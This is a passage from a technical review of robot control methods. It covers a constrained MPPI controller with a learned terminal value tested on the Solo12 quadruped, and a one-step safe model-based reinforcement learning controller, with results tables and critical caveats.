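where $V$ estimates the reward after the horizon, already reduced for later violations. Rewards must not be negative, since otherwise a violation could improve the score by shrinking a loss.

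A late violation lowers a plan's score more when the score includes a terminal value. Suppose a plan earns a reward of 1 at each of eight steps, ignoring the ordinary discount $\gamma_0$. If a violation at the last step gives $\delta = 0.5$, the score falls from 8 to 7.5 without a terminal value, and from 18 to 12.5 with a terminal value of 10.

Crestaz and colleagues train the value function in a simulator before deployment. They collect states where sampled plans end, run the controller from those states and apply temporal-difference learning to the recorded transitions. The controller then plans with the same kind of simulator instead of learning a dynamics model from scratch, and its score includes no measure of model uncertainty.

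The controller was tested on Solo12, a four-legged robot. On flat ground it matched the rewards of DIAL-MPC, the MPPI variant it is based on, with eight steps instead of 16 and 512 samples instead of 1,024 to 2,048. Each control step took 7 milliseconds instead of 15.3. The paper reports 5 to 10 times fewer simulation steps, though its stated settings give a factor of about 4 to 8.

On slopes and stairs, they compared it in simulation with a version of DIAL-MPC that handles constraints through penalties in the reward. Each result averages 20 episodes, and "violation" is the average size of the violations relative to a reference value:

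| Terrain and horizon | DIAL-MPC with penalties: success | Violation | TD-CD-MPPI: success | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, 10 steps | 30% | 33.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Slope, 20 steps | 100% | 44.7% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Stairs, 10 steps | 5% | 61.4% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Stairs, 20 steps | 50% | 69.7% | 85% | 6.3% |

The longer horizon helped DIAL-MPC complete the course, but violations increased for both controllers. TD-CD-MPPI succeeded every time on the slope, so early falls that cut episodes short cannot explain its increase there. Violations may have increased because longer plans are harder to search.

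The low violation rates seem to come from the constraint handling rather than the terminal value. When Crestaz and colleagues removed the terminal value, the controller satisfied the constraints about equally well but again needed a long horizon to perform well. Many of the constraints concern joint positions, speeds and accelerations, which a short rollout can check directly. The result may therefore not apply to dangers like the wall, where the robot must act long before the violation.

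Because of the discount, danger far in the future has little effect on the value. With $\gamma_0 = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 40 steps later counts 1.5% as much. If each simulated step lasts as long as the robot's control interval of 0.02 seconds, 40 steps take 0.8 seconds.

The value transferred to new conditions. Crestaz and colleagues trained it on flat ground and used it unchanged on slopes and stairs. The real robot also walked with an extra load of about 20% of its weight. However, they gave the planner the correct terrain in the slope and stair comparison and added the load to its model. The tests are therefore better evidence that the controller can tolerate an imperfect value than that it can tolerate an imperfect model.

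### Planning only one step ahead

Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the horizon to a single step. Their controller combines a learned terminal cost with a barrier condition on the safety margin. On a small linear system with known dynamics and random disturbances, they compared it with a controller that planned 12 steps ahead without learning. The two controllers violated the constraints at similar rates, 0.08% and 0.10%, but the one-step controller needed almost 100 times less computation. The one-step controller's violation rate during training was 0.09%.

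The barrier can replace a long horizon only if its margin accounts for how the system moves. If the margin is the distance to the wall and may shrink by 70% per step, the robot can drive at 2 m/s until it is about 0.3 m away. If the margin is the distance minus the stopping distance, it is already negative at 1.9 m at that speed. Airaldi and colleagues assume that the controller can always find an action that satisfies the condition, which would be false if the margin were only the distance to the wall.

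A short horizon also reduces the number of samples needed for a guarantee, because the controller chooses fewer values at once. For this system, keeping the probability of a violation over 30 steps below 5%, with 95% confidence that each decision meets its share of that limit, requires about 6,000 samples per decision with a one-step horizon and 32,000 with a 12-step horizon, according to the paper's bound. The experiment used 32 samples and penalized violations rather than forbidding them, so its low violation rates are an empirical result that the guarantee does not cover.
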